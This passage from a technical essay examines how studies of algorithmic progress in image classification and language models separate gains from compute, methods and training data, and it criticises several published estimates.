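| AlexNet to ViT-H/14 | 38.3 | 5.4 | 43.7 | 44.4 | 11.9 |
| ResNet-50 to ViT-H/14 | 29.2 | 6.0 | 35.2 | 43.4 | 21.4 |
| ResNeXt-101 to ViT-H/14 | 24.6 | 5.5 | 30.1 | 45.3 | 24.5 |

Methods account for about two-thirds of the gain from AlexNet to ResNet-50, which were trained on the same images, but 43.7% of the gain from AlexNet to ViT-H/14, which was trained on extra images. The extra images account for 11.9% of the gain to ViT-H/14, which explains only part of the drop in methods' share. Methods and compute split the rest of that gain almost equally, so methods' share is still below two-thirds when the extra images are excluded. The rest of the drop comes from compute, which had grown much more by the time of ViT-H/14.

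The share attributed to images doubles when the comparison starts from ResNet-50 instead of AlexNet. All of the growth in images came after ResNet-50, while much of the progress in methods came before it. Epoch AI, where both researchers worked, summarises all the pairs as roughly 45% compute, 45% algorithms and 10% data. This is a fair average, but it combines pairs in which the number of images stayed the same with pairs in which it grew a lot.

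The 10% covers the gain from more images, so it differs from the data share used for language models, which concerns better data. The equation only counts images, so it cannot estimate the effect of better data. If the private collections were more useful per image than ImageNet, or became more useful over time, part of that advantage may be counted under methods.

When Erdil and Besiroglu repeated the calculation using log-odds instead of plain accuracy, most shares in the table moved by less than two points. However, their original table contains an obvious mistake in a column not shown here. It lists the fall in error rate from AlexNet to ResNet-50 as 23.7 points, but the rows for ViT-H/14 imply about 14. The mistake probably affects only that column.

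### The cost of leaving out extra images

If every model is trained on the same number of images, the last term of the equation for D is zero and nobody can estimate how much additional images would help. That matters little for a fixed-data rate, but the two kinds of progress in methods also become much harder to separate, because both raise accuracy year by year.

In the equation, the two kinds of progress differ in how their value changes as compute grows. Compute-augmenting progress becomes less valuable as σ(C) approaches 1, because extra compute, real or effective, no longer helps much. Data-augmenting progress remains valuable because it raises the limit on performance. We can therefore see data-augmenting progress clearly only in models with so much compute that the images limit their performance.

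Few models trained only on ImageNet use enough compute for a further year of data-augmenting progress to add as much accuracy as a further year of compute-augmenting progress. Under the published estimates, a 2022 model trained on the standard images would need about 80,000 times AlexNet's compute to reach that point. For a ResNet-50, this would take more than a million passes through the training set. A larger network would need fewer passes, but developers with that much compute have an obvious reason to collect more images.

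This also limits what we can conclude from Erdil and Besiroglu's finding that compute-augmenting progress explains 4 to 11 times as much of the gain as data-augmenting progress. Researchers may rarely have found ways to learn more from each photograph. But they mostly trained models at scales where such an improvement would have made little difference to accuracy, and the estimated data trend is so uncertain that the true value could be several times larger or zero. The fit can estimate the effect of images only because it includes models trained on extra data, and a simple count of images is least reliable for those models.

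### Halving times at different accuracies

Erdil and Besiroglu criticise Hernandez and Brown for measuring progress at a single, fairly low accuracy. In an appendix, they report halving times for five accuracy targets, shown in the table below, and conclude that the choice of target can change the halving time by a factor of ten. The last column, calculated from their point estimates, gives the compute that a 2012 recipe would need to reach each target on the standard images.

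| Target top-1 accuracy | Halving time (months) | Compute needed with a 2012 recipe (AlexNet = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 | 0.8 |
| 70% | 7.46 | 53 |
| 80% | 6.71 | about 100,000 |
| 84% | 5.35 | about 450 million |
| 88% | 0.67 | no amount is enough |

The halving time shortens because of data-augmenting progress. Let *p* be the target and *s* the accuracy that unlimited compute would give in a particular year, which is σ(D). Differentiating the equation gives the logarithmic rate at which the required compute falls:

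rate = [0.159 + 0.019 × (1 − s) / (1 − p/s)] / 0.154

The second term has little effect when the target is far below the limit. For 2012, when the limit was 85.6%, the fraction after 0.019 is about 0.5 for a 60% target and almost 8 for an 84% target. When the target is that close to the limit, a slight increase in the limit greatly reduces the compute needed, because the last few points are so hard to reach with compute alone.

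The factor of ten comes entirely from the 88% target. Between 60% and 84%, the halving time falls by less than a third. The accuracy limit for the standard images, again using the point estimates, rises from 85.6% in 2012 to 87.8% in 2022, so models trained on them cannot reach 88% until about 2023. Before then, the compute required is infinite, so it has no halving time. Erdil and Besiroglu do not explain how they arrived at 0.67 months, but they may have used slightly different parameter values.

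They report that recent top models had reached around 87% without additional training data, citing a 2021 paper by Jiang and colleagues. A target of 88% therefore extrapolates beyond anything the ImageNet-only models in their study had achieved. The lower targets require extrapolation for 2012 instead. ImageNet-only models had reached 80% and 84% by 2022, but nobody has trained a 2012 network with 100,000 times AlexNet's compute, let alone 450 million times. The long-run halving time depends on both ends of the period, and at these targets the 2012 estimate comes purely from the shape of the curve.

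The curve may well be wrong at high accuracies. Its limit for 2021 is 87.6%, and the equation implies that reaching 87% would take about 35 million times AlexNet's compute, or more than 10^25 FLOP, an implausible amount for training on 1.28 million photographs. Random error in the fit could explain some of this, but the limit could also be too low. If so, the halving times at 84% and 88% are too short, and the true values are closer to the seven or eight months found at lower accuracies.

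In replies on LessWrong, the researchers caution against using the equation to make predictions for unusual combinations of dataset size, compute and methods, and an ImageNet-only model with nearly unlimited compute is an extreme example. They also note that the equation assumes perfect accuracy with infinite compute and data, although perhaps 1–2% of ImageNet's labels are wrong. They call ImageNet a bad benchmark for computer vision and say they used it only because older models have no scores on better ones.

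### Why the two ImageNet estimates differ

Erdil and Besiroglu give two reasons why their halving time is shorter than Hernandez and Brown's. The first is the low accuracy target. But their table gives a halving time of 7.72 months at 60% accuracy, which is close to AlexNet's accuracy, and that is less than half of Hernandez and Brown's 16 months. If their equation is right, the choice of target explains very little of the difference.

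Erdil and Besiroglu's second reason is that better software libraries helped the retrained networks, including AlexNet, so Hernandez and Brown's comparison misses those improvements. But faster libraries don't change a count of FLOP, so they could affect Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate only through the models whose compute the two inferred from training time. A faster library shortens those models' training runs and makes their compute look smaller than it was.

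The papers also give different top-1 accuracies for AlexNet, the starting point. Erdil and Besiroglu give about 63%, while Desislavov and colleagues list 56.5% for a single network tested on one crop of each image. The higher figure appears to belong to the 2012 contest entry, not to a single network. A baseline that is too high would make later progress look slower, so it can't explain Erdil and Besiroglu's shorter halving time, and AlexNet is only one of 124 models.

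Fits to published models can also be biased because developers choose how much compute to use partly according to how good their methods are, a problem that retraining mostly avoids. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) explains that the bias can go in either direction. If teams with unusually good methods for their year also train at a larger scale, the fit will attribute some of the gains from better methods to scale, and progress will look slower than it was. If those teams use less compute, progress will look faster than it was.

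Both patterns are plausible in image recognition. Large laboratories may have had both the best methods and the most hardware, but the designers of small networks such as the ShuffleNets deliberately combined good methods with very little compute.

Whitfill's note is about a later estimate for language models, and he simulated the bias using that study's dataset sizes and dates. With a true rate of progress of 45% a year, the fit gave 16.5% when the correlation between dataset size and unmeasured quality of methods was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. He warns against taking the exact values seriously, since they depend on how much the quality of methods varies between laboratories. But he argues that the problem affects almost all estimates from observational data, which would include the one for ImageNet.

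His preferred remedy is an experiment in which the researcher assigns the compute or the methods. Hernandez and Brown's retraining comes close, and neither extra images nor the developers' compute budgets could have affected its result.

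## What counts as the same training data

Hernandez and Brown's networks all learned from the same 1.28 million labelled photographs, but this does not establish that their data was constant, because developers rarely pass the photographs to a network unchanged. They crop, recolour, blend or enlarge them, replace their labels with another model's output, or leave some of them out. Some of these steps are better methods, while others add information from elsewhere without changing the number of training images.

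### A 1989 network with modern methods

In 2022 the researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a network that Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained in 1989 to read handwritten digits. The original 7,291 training images appear to be lost, so he substituted digits from MNIST, a later collection, shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels. He then kept these images fixed while modernising the methods step by step. Each row of the table adds a change to the row above it.

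| Methods | Passes over the images | Mistakes on 2,007 test digits |
|---|---|---|
| As in 1989 | 23 | 82 |
| Modern loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) | 23 | 87 |
| Modern optimiser | 23 | 72 |
| Training images shifted by up to one pixel | 60 | 43 |
| Dropout (randomly switching off units) and a simpler activation function | 80 | 32 |

The error rate fell by about 60% on the same images. Compute also rose, although Erdil and Besiroglu describe the improvement as a gain without additional compute or data. The final version makes 80 passes over the images instead of 23, and Karpathy put the increase in training time at almost fourfold. The extra compute alone would not have produced the improvement, because extra passes barely helped the original network.

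The shifted images produced the largest improvement, 29 fewer mistakes. If a shifted digit counts as a new training example, more than half of the total improvement is due to data rather than methods.

Karpathy also tried training on more real data. With 50,000 digits, the 1989 methods made 54 mistakes and the modern methods made 24. On a log scale, the modern methods account for 66% to 77% of the total fall from 82 mistakes to 24, depending on whether the methods or the data change first. These percentages are shares of the reduction in error, not of any saving in compute, and the run with 54 mistakes processed about 30 times as many images as the original. With counts this small, the modern methods' improvement from 32 mistakes to 24 with more data could also be partly chance.

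Karpathy tried a miniature Vision Transformer with roughly as many parameters and operations as the old network, but it could not match the convolutional design. Transformers do very well with far more images and compute, as ViT-H/14 shows, so a small fixed training set can hide the value of a method that works well only at a larger scale.

### Cropped, recoloured and mixed images

Random crops and mirror images have been common forms of data augmentation in ImageNet training since GoogLeNet, according to *ResNet strikes back* (Wightman, Touvron and Jégou, 2021). Newer recipes add random distortions of shape and colour, as well as Mixup, which blends two photographs, and CutMix, which pastes part of one photograph onto another. With either method, the network has to recognise what is in both photographs.

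Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?*, converted augmentation into a number of real images. They trained networks on subsets of CINIC-10, a collection of about 200,000 tiny images, and fitted one curve of accuracy against the number of images for each kind of augmentation, plus a reference curve for no augmentation. For *x* training images,

extra images = f_ref⁻¹(f_aug(x)) − x

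where f_aug(x) is the accuracy with augmentation and f_ref⁻¹ gives the number of images that an unaugmented network needs for that accuracy. With 50,000 images, a policy called TrivialAug, which draws at random from 14 alterations and adds crops and mirroring, was worth about 100,000 more.

TrivialAug's benefit faded as the number of real images grew, because its altered images differ from real ones. When Geiping and colleagues replaced each image with a single altered copy, accuracy fell. Mirroring alone helped less on small sets but kept helping as the sets grew larger. On the fitted curves it still helped at 350,000 images, though this extrapolates beyond the size of the collection.

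Steiner, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021), in *How to train your ViT?*, found that at ImageNet's scale, augmentation and regularisation (techniques such as dropout that discourage a network from memorising its training set) could raise accuracy roughly as much as training on ten times more images. The best Vision Transformers trained with these techniques for 300 passes over ImageNet's 1.3 million images were about as accurate on ImageNet as the same networks trained without them for 30 passes over ImageNet-21k's 13 million images, and the compute was about the same.

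The gain from augmentation counts as an improvement in methods, because no new photograph enters the training set. Augmentation does use knowledge from outside the dataset, such as the fact that a mirrored dog is still a dog, but so does the design of convolutional networks, which assumes that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. Both rely on general rules that fit in a few lines of code, apply to almost any collection of photographs, and don't contain information about what a particular breed of dog looks like.

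Erdil and Besiroglu also count such gains as improvements in methods, which they class as data-augmenting progress. According to their point estimates, which are very uncertain, improvements in methods took between seven and eight years to match the effect of a tenfold increase in images.

Altered copies of photographs do not fully replace new ones. Steiner and colleagues also adapted their networks to 19 other visual tasks. With equal compute, the networks trained on ImageNet-21k were clearly better on those tasks, though the difference on ImageNet itself was much less apparent. Augmentation would therefore replace less new data if the comparison used those tasks instead of ImageNet.

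### More passes and larger images

Wightman and colleagues retrained essentially the 2015 ResNet-50 architecture on the standard images with three modern recipes. The relative compute in the table below is passes multiplied by pixels per image, which is a good approximation for a convolutional network.

| Recipe | Passes | Training image size (pixels) | Compute (2015 recipe = 1) | Top-1 accuracy |
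|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2015 | 90 | 224 × 224 | 1.0 | 75.3% |
| Short | 100 | 160 × 160 | 0.57 | 78.1% |
| Medium | 300 | 224 × 224 | 3.3 | 79.8% |
| Long | 600 | 224 × 224 | 6.7 | 80.4% |

The short recipe gains 2.8 points over the original with little more than half the compute. A small part of this gain may come from scoring, because the newer recipes crop the test images less tightly. The rest comes from the methods. The long recipe gains another 2.3 points over the short one with about 12 times more compute, so that gain is mostly due to compute.

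Extra passes over the same images can lower accuracy if the training method does not prevent overfitting. *Revisiting ResNets* (Bello, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) trained a larger network, ResNet-200, and found that going from 90 to 350 passes lowered its accuracy from 79.3% to 78.8% because it began to overfit, learning details of the training images that do not carry over to new ones. Regularisation, augmentation and other changes to the training method then raised accuracy to 82.2% with the same architecture and images. The gain therefore came from methods and compute together, not from data.

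Training at higher resolution also counts as using the same data, though this is slightly less obvious. ImageNet's photographs vary in size, and developers shrink most of them before training. A network that trains on images 448 pixels wide can use details that disappear at 224, but those details were already in the original photographs. Doubling the width and height roughly quadruples the operations per image, and the FLOP count includes this increase. Bello and colleagues tested sizes from 128 to 448 pixels and found diminishing returns above 320. Choosing a good size for a given amount of compute is part of the method.

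### New labels for the same photographs

Labels are also data, and ImageNet's are crude. Each photograph has one label, even if it contains several objects. Random cropping makes this worse because each crop keeps the photograph's label, so a patch of grass may be labelled "ox". Yun, Oh and colleagues (2021) estimate in *Re-labeling ImageNet* that 8% of the crops in standard training contain no part of the labelled object.

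People could correct the labels, but Yun and colleagues point out that five human experts needed more than three months to label 2,000 images completely. At that rate, the training set would take them about 160 years. Human corrections would also clearly be new data, because they would add information that the original labels lack.

Yun and colleagues instead generated the labels with another network, EfficientNet-L2, which had been trained on the JFT collection. It assigned class probabilities to each region of each photograph. A ResNet-50 trained on the new labels reached 78.9%, against 77.5% with the original ones. Labels from a weaker network, EfficientNet-B1, lowered the accuracy to 76.1%.

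They also tested which properties of the labels mattered:

| Labels used to train ResNet-50 | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original, one per image | 77.5% |
| Machine-made, one per image | 77.5% |
| Machine-made, several per image | 78.5% |
| Machine-made, one per region | 78.4% |
| Machine-made, several per region | 78.9% |

The gain came from labels that describe more of each picture, not simply from correcting wrong labels, since machine-made labels in the original format gave no gain. But the annotator learned to recognize what is in each region partly from hundreds of millions of outside images, so the 1.4-point gain can't be credited entirely to either methods or data.

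A related experiment separates the two better. Vision Transformers represent each patch of an image as a token. In *All Tokens Matter*, Jiang, Hou and colleagues (2021) gave every patch its own machine-made label, a method they called token labelling. Their small model reached 82.5% with the original labels, 83.3% with token labels from an annotator trained only on ImageNet, and 83.5% with token labels from the JFT-trained EfficientNet-L2.

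Four-fifths of the one-point gain therefore needed no outside images. The remaining 0.2 points could be due to chance. Wightman and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with 100 different random seeds and found a standard deviation of about 0.1 points, so two runs could easily differ by 0.2. The two annotators also had different architectures, which may explain some of the difference. Still, the result suggests that most of the benefit of token labelling comes from methods, at least for this model.

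### Teachers, and outside images without human labels

Both of these labelling schemes are close to distillation, in which one network learns to reproduce the outputs of another, called the teacher. Yun and colleagues describe their scheme as an efficient form of distillation. A teacher's outputs contain more information than a label does. They might show that a photograph of one dog breed looks a little like another breed.

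If the teacher trained only on ImageNet, everything the student learns comes from the original images and labels, so the gain is due to methods. A teacher trained on outside images can pass some of what it learned from them to the student through its outputs. The student's training set looks the same in both cases, and either student would count as trained on 1.28 million images in Erdil and Besiroglu's equation. Erdil and Besiroglu treat Jiang and colleagues' best models as having no additional training data, which is correct because the annotator used for those models was trained only on ImageNet.

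Distillation also uses compute that a count of the student's training run leaves out. In Yun and colleagues' experiment, writing the labels took about 10 GPU-hours, and training the ResNet-50 took 328 GPU-hours (about 14 GPU-days). But they say that training an annotator of this kind takes hundreds of GPU-days or TPU-days. If the student needs less compute than an older network to reach the same accuracy, part of the apparent saving may be compute already used to train the teacher. One teacher can serve many students, so counting all of its compute toward each one would overstate the total, but leaving it out makes progress look faster than it was.

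In pseudo-labelling, a teacher model labels photographs that no person has labelled. Noisy Student, the extra-data model discussed earlier, used 130 million of them, and Bello and colleagues report that its best version reached 88.4% on ImageNet. Their own ResNets reached 86.2% with a similar number of pseudo-labelled images. The photographs are new even if the teacher learned only from ImageNet, so the benefit of having them counts as an effect of data. The technique for using them is a method, and the accuracy figures do not separate its effect from that of the data.

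A comparison can still hold such an enlarged set constant. Bello and colleagues report that their ResNet trained 4.7 times faster than the corresponding Noisy Student network on Google's TPU chips, with both using pseudo-labelled images. Outside images therefore do not explain the speedup, though it is a saving in time and not necessarily in FLOP. A fixed-data rate requires every model in the comparison to use the same data, but that data need not be the standard ImageNet set.

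### Leaving out photographs

Pruning removes training images that contribute little. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) found that they could drop 20% of ImageNet with almost no loss of accuracy. To choose the images, they used a network trained on ImageNet without labels. They grouped images that the network represented similarly, then removed those closest to the centre of their group. These were the most typical images, and many were nearly redundant.

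Training for the same number of passes on a set 20% smaller takes 20% less compute, a compute multiplier of 1.25. At Hernandez and Brown's rate, this equals about five months of progress. The multiplier leaves out the compute needed for the network that chose the images. Sorscher and colleagues also found that accuracy often rose if they used some of the saved compute for extra passes over the remaining images, so developers may prefer to give up part of the saving.

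Pruning a training set is hard to classify as a change in methods or in data. A program selected the examples without outside information, so pruning looks like a method. But it produces a better training set, and when language model developers filter web text, the gain counts as better data. Counting the same operation as a method in image classification and as data in language modeling would bias any comparison between the two fields.

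Pruning ImageNet probably also yields a smaller gain than pruning raw data would because, as Sorscher and colleagues note, its builders had already removed uninformative images. A fixed-data rate measured on ImageNet therefore starts from a training set that was already fairly clean in 2012.

### Methods that suit ImageNet

Even when the training set stays constant, methods can adapt to it. For years, researchers kept ideas that raised ImageNet scores and dropped many that did not. Some of the ideas they kept may work better on ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes than on other data. If so, the rate of progress measured on fixed data is accurate for ImageNet but overstates how quickly methods improve in general.

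Researchers could have fitted their methods to the test images, the training images or both. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) investigated the first possibility. They followed the original procedure to build a new test set of 10,000 photographs from the same website, Flickr, and a similar period. Crowd workers again confirmed what each picture showed. They then scored existing models, from AlexNet to the best of 2018, without retraining them on new data.

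The drop of 11 to 14 points in accuracy on the new test images is not strong evidence of fitting to the old ones. If years of tuning had produced gains only on the old images, the newest models should have lost the most. The ranking barely changed, and each extra point on the old test set corresponded to 1.11 points on the new one. From AlexNet to PNASNet, the most accurate model tested, accuracy rose by 26.4 points on the old images and 28.2 on the new.

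Recht and colleagues think the new photographs were harder. When they chose pictures that a larger share of crowd workers had matched to the label, average accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original test set instead of 12 points lower. They acknowledge that reusing the old test set could still have inflated every model's score by about the same amount, which would matter little for a comparison between old and new methods.

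The experiment with new test photographs provides good evidence that progress on ImageNet was not just fitting to the original test images. It cannot show whether methods came to suit the training images, because every model had learned from the original training set and the new photographs were of the same classes and from the same source. A method that worked unusually well for this kind of collection would do well on both test sets.

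Testing that possibility would require training old and new methods on a different collection and comparing the savings in compute. Recht and colleagues mention a partial test by Kornblith and colleagues, who adapted ImageNet models to other image datasets and found that the models that did better on ImageNet usually did better on those too. This suggests that much of the progress carries over. But the test measured accuracy after adaptation, and a method could keep its rank while saving much less compute.

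How well some methods work does depend on the dataset. Steiner and colleagues found that almost any augmentation or regularisation helped their networks on the standard ImageNet images, but on ImageNet-21k, with the same compute, it made all but the largest networks worse. When Sorscher and colleagues moved from small datasets to ImageNet, they found that most existing ways of choosing images to prune worked poorly.

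These results make some fitting to ImageNet likely, but they do not measure its effect in compute. They also concern augmentation and pruning more than architecture, where Hernandez and Brown found much of their gain. The error can go the other way too, as Karpathy's Vision Transformer shows, because a method that needs more images than ImageNet has will look worse on ImageNet than it would with more data.

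### A rule for fixed-data comparisons

Models have the same training data if everything used to train them, including any teacher or annotator, drew only on the same images and labels. A student of a teacher trained on the same ImageNet data can therefore stay in the comparison, but a student of a JFT-trained teacher cannot. General knowledge that people write into a recipe, such as the rule that mirroring a photograph keeps its label, counts as method rather than data. Pruned training sets should stay out when the purpose is a comparison with language models, because filtering counts as data in that comparison.

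The networks in Hernandez and Brown's series count as having the same training data, since they used the standard photographs and labels. To hold the data fixed in a collection of published results such as Erdil and Besiroglu's, someone would have to remove the models trained on extra data, then check where the remaining models' labels came from and what data any teacher models were trained on. A model with exactly 1.28 million training images can still have learned indirectly from hundreds of millions of others, through its labels or a teacher model.

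## Language-model estimates made while the corpora changed

Language models have no standard training set like ImageNet. Between 2012 and 2023, developers moved from small benchmark collections to huge corpora of web text. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate of algorithmic progress in language modelling, using models from that whole period. It adapts Erdil and Besiroglu's method of fitting an equation with yearly trends to published results.

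### A scaling law with yearly trends

The estimates use loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts each next token of a text it did not train on. Papers usually report it as perplexity, which is e^loss. A perplexity of 20 means roughly that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The test texts come from the news articles in Penn Treebank and the Wikipedia articles in WikiText. Ho and colleagues found the necessary details for 231 models.

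They started from a scaling law, an equation that predicts loss from the size of a model and the amount of text it trains on:

L = E + A / N^a + B / D^b

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, and the exponents a and b determine how quickly more of each one helps. To represent progress, they replaced N and D with effective quantities that grow every year:

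N_eff = N × e^(g_N × years)

D_eff = D × e^(g_D × years)

Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so effective compute grows at the sum of the two rates:

halving time = ln 2 / (g_N + g_D)

The published coefficients imply that g_N is about 0.06 and g_D about 0.90, which give a halving time of 8.7 months. The reported figure of 8.4 months is the median over bootstrap samples, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. It corresponds to a yearly factor of 2.7 (1.8 to 6.4) and is very close to Erdil and Besiroglu's nine months for images. The preferred fit sets E to zero because the data are too noisy to estimate it, but including E gives almost the same halving time, 8.8 months.

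Ho and colleagues extrapolate that algorithmic progress between 2014 and 2023 had the same effect as increasing compute about 22,000-fold, while actual compute grew about a million-fold. If the required compute had halved every 8.4 months, the gain over those nine years would be only about 7,400-fold. The 22,000 figure is based on the combined results of their ten best equations, whose median halving time was 7.8 months. They caution that no comparison in their dataset shows a gain as large as 10,000-fold, and that some innovations save more compute at larger scales.

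### How a cleaner corpus becomes "data efficiency"

Suppose a team trains a one-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens of raw web text. Two years later, another team trains the same network with the same settings on 20 billion tokens of web text filtered to remove spam and duplicates. The second model reaches a loss that would have taken the first team 40 billion raw tokens.

Both models have the same N, D and training compute. The equation has no term for token quality, so only the difference in dates can account for the lower loss. The cleaner text had the same effect as twice as many tokens, so the best explanation within the equation is that D_eff doubled in two years. Effective compute, 6 × N_eff × D_eff, then doubles too. The cleaner corpus therefore shortens the estimated halving time exactly as a better optimiser would.

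Small improvements in loss also correspond to large gains in effective data. The fitted exponent on data is about 0.04, so doubling the number of tokens lowers the data term of the equation by only 2.7%. If better text (or a better method) lowered that term by 10%, the improvement would count as a 14-fold increase in effective data in the fit.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that whether data requirements fell because of better data or better algorithms is "not a question that our model equips us to answer". But Epoch AI's summary of the study attributes 60–95% of performance gains to more compute and training data and the remaining 5–40% to "novel algorithms", without mentioning that the remainder includes the effect of data quality.

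The study does identify two large gains from methods. It estimates that the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 (3.3 to 45.7), and that a better balance between parameters and training tokens, known as Chinchilla scaling, cut it by up to a factor of 4. Together these give a factor of up to 29, about a third of the 22,000-fold gain on a logarithmic scale. But even the transformer's factor may include some benefit from data, because the fit compares transformers with other networks, and transformers were probably trained on large web corpora more often.

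### Is the split between data and parameters reliable?

Ho and colleagues used Shapley values to divide the improvement from one model to another into four parts. The table gives some of their results as percentages of the predicted improvement in perplexity. The RNN and LSTM are recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one token at a time.

| From and to | More parameters | More tokens | Parameter efficiency | Data efficiency |
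|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 12.7 | 46.5 | 4.9 | 35.9 |
| RNN (2012) to Transformer (2018) | 40.8 | 26.3 | 3.7 | 29.2 |
| RNN (2012) to GPT-3 (2021) | 48.6 | 32.4 | 2.1 | 16.8 |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-2 (2019) | 48.7 | 46.3 | 0.6 | 4.3 |
| Transformer (2018) to Gopher (2021) | 56.1 | 31.1 | 1.5 | 11.3 |

Data efficiency makes up 87% to 89% of the two efficiency columns combined in all twelve pairs that the study lists. The percentage is nearly constant because it follows from an equation in which both kinds of efficiency grow at constant rates, so the twelve pairs are not separate findings. Taken at face value, the percentage would be a rough ceiling on the data share, since cleaner text should appear mostly as data efficiency, as should any method that learns more from each token.

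The split is also the reverse of the one for images, where *Revisiting algorithmic progress* classifies more than 75% of the progress in methods as compute-augmenting. This difference is weak evidence that text improved while photographs did not, because neither yearly trend in the language fit is statistically different from zero and the split changes a lot between versions of the fit in the language study's appendices. The next table converts the published coefficients into yearly factors.

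| Version of the fit | Effective parameters, per year | Effective data, per year | Both together | Share of data efficiency, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 1.06 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 94% |
| With irreducible loss E | 1.12 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 87% |
| Allowing for similarities between models from one paper | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 60% |
| With a separate term for transformers | 0.64 | 6.7 | 4.3 | over 100% |

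The last row implies that later methods made worse use of each parameter, which is hard to believe. The total is steadier because when the estimate of one trend is too high, the estimate of the other is usually too low.

For models left out of the fit, the average squared prediction error is 0.0487 with an equation that assigns all progress to data efficiency, 0.0493 with one that assigns it all to parameter efficiency, and 0.0486 with the preferred equation, which allows both. Equations with no progress have a much larger error, about 0.063. The dataset therefore provides good evidence that models became more efficient, but almost none about which kind of efficiency improved.

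Anson Ho, the study's first author, later warned in Epoch AI's essay on software progress that small changes to how the fit is optimised sometimes shift the attribution of most of the gains to parameter efficiency. He considers the estimated split weak evidence that data matters most.

### Models that learned from the benchmark's own text

Early language models often trained only on the training portion of the benchmark used to score them. Such a model scored on WikiText, for example, had trained only on other Wikipedia articles. Later models generally trained on larger collections first. Ho and colleagues say that most of the models they studied are of the later type, so they expect the change to have had little effect.

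That is doubtful, because by their own count, 127 of the 230 models they compared by architecture are not transformers. Most of those are recurrent networks, which researchers usually trained on the benchmark's own text.

The change in training corpora could bias the estimate in either direction. Training on web text instead of Wikipedia puts a model at a disadvantage on WikiText, which would make progress look slower. GPT-2's developers, for example, removed Wikipedia from its corpus. When later developers put Wikipedia back in, scores would have risen even without better methods.

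Changing the sources in a corpus can greatly reduce perplexity even if the corpus doesn't grow. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding Wikipedia and other high-quality sources to the training data of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, without enlarging the corpus, reduced perplexity on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59. They estimate that an average year of algorithmic progress reduces perplexity by about 10%, so the change of corpus was equivalent to nearly four years of average progress. However, much of the benefit probably came from the new text's similarity to the test rather than its general quality.

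None of the study's 20 equations has a term for where the training text came from. Some have separate constants for each benchmark, and others account for the architecture, the vocabulary size or the number of passes over the text. A fit restricted to models that trained only on WikiText-103, the larger of the two WikiText training sets, would come closest to a rate of progress for language models on fixed data. The researchers published their data and code, but someone would still have to check what each model trained on before running that fit.

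Ho and colleagues tested whether the pace of progress changed at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after each date, but the difference was pronounced only for 2017. That was two years before GPT-2, so the test gives no clear sign of a jump when web corpora came into use. They warn that the test can miss weaker effects.

Early researchers made many passes over their small training sets, which further complicates the estimate. The main fit uses only the size of the training set, so it ignores the compute used for repeated passes. If every token processed is counted, the median halving time falls to 3.5 months when models with an unknown number of passes are left out, and is 9.1 months when those models are assumed to have made one pass.

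### Rates measured with capability benchmarks

Loss on Wikipedia articles is a poor guide to whether a model can write a program or solve a maths problem. Benchmarks test these abilities directly, but the best models soon get nearly full marks, so no single benchmark covers a long period. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale. It treats each score as depending on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, so that models can be compared even if they never took the same test.

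They then related capability to training compute:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models. Models in a family share their methods and data, so differences in capability should come from compute. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of about 6 each year (e^(0.297/0.168)), halving every 4.6 months.

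Because b is whatever compute does not explain, it rises when either methods or data improve, so this approach separates the two no better than the fit to loss did. The result is also very sensitive to k. Estimating k from the Llama 2 family alone gives a factor of 4 a year, while using Llama 3.1 gives 20. The full range across families is 1 to 50 in the paper and 2 to 50 in Epoch AI's essay. Estimating k from all models instead gives 2.7 or 3.5, depending on which models define the frontier, and an ordinary regression gives 20.

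Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use a different measure of capability, a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete with a given reliability. They argue that spending on compute also drives algorithmic progress, so slower growth in compute would slow algorithmic progress too. In one projection, models complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability seven years later than a simple extrapolation suggests.

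| Estimate | Yardstick | Yearly factor | Halving time (months) | Range of yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss on WikiText and Penn Treebank | 2.7 | 8.4 | 1.8 to 6.4 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Time horizon | 3 | 7.6 | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 38 benchmarks combined | 6 | 4.6 | 2 to 50 |

The rate for Whitfill and colleagues comes from Epoch AI's essay. The essay also widens the 2024 study's interval to between 1.5 and 64 times a year, based on updated data, and lists a median of 16 times a year from work by Aaron Scher. Ho's best guess, including post-training, is 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

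The estimates based on capability tend to be higher than the one based on loss, as they would be if training data had become better targeted. But the ranges overlap almost completely, and the studies also differ in other ways. The 2024 study covers only pretraining, the main run on text, and ends in 2023. The 2025 scores include those of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering and so use extra compute that isn't counted in training FLOP.

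Close agreement between published rates also offers little reassurance, because the rates may measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in February 2026, lists halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. These come from the 2024 fit to loss, a guess by Anthropic head Dario Amodei, and an estimate based on prices.

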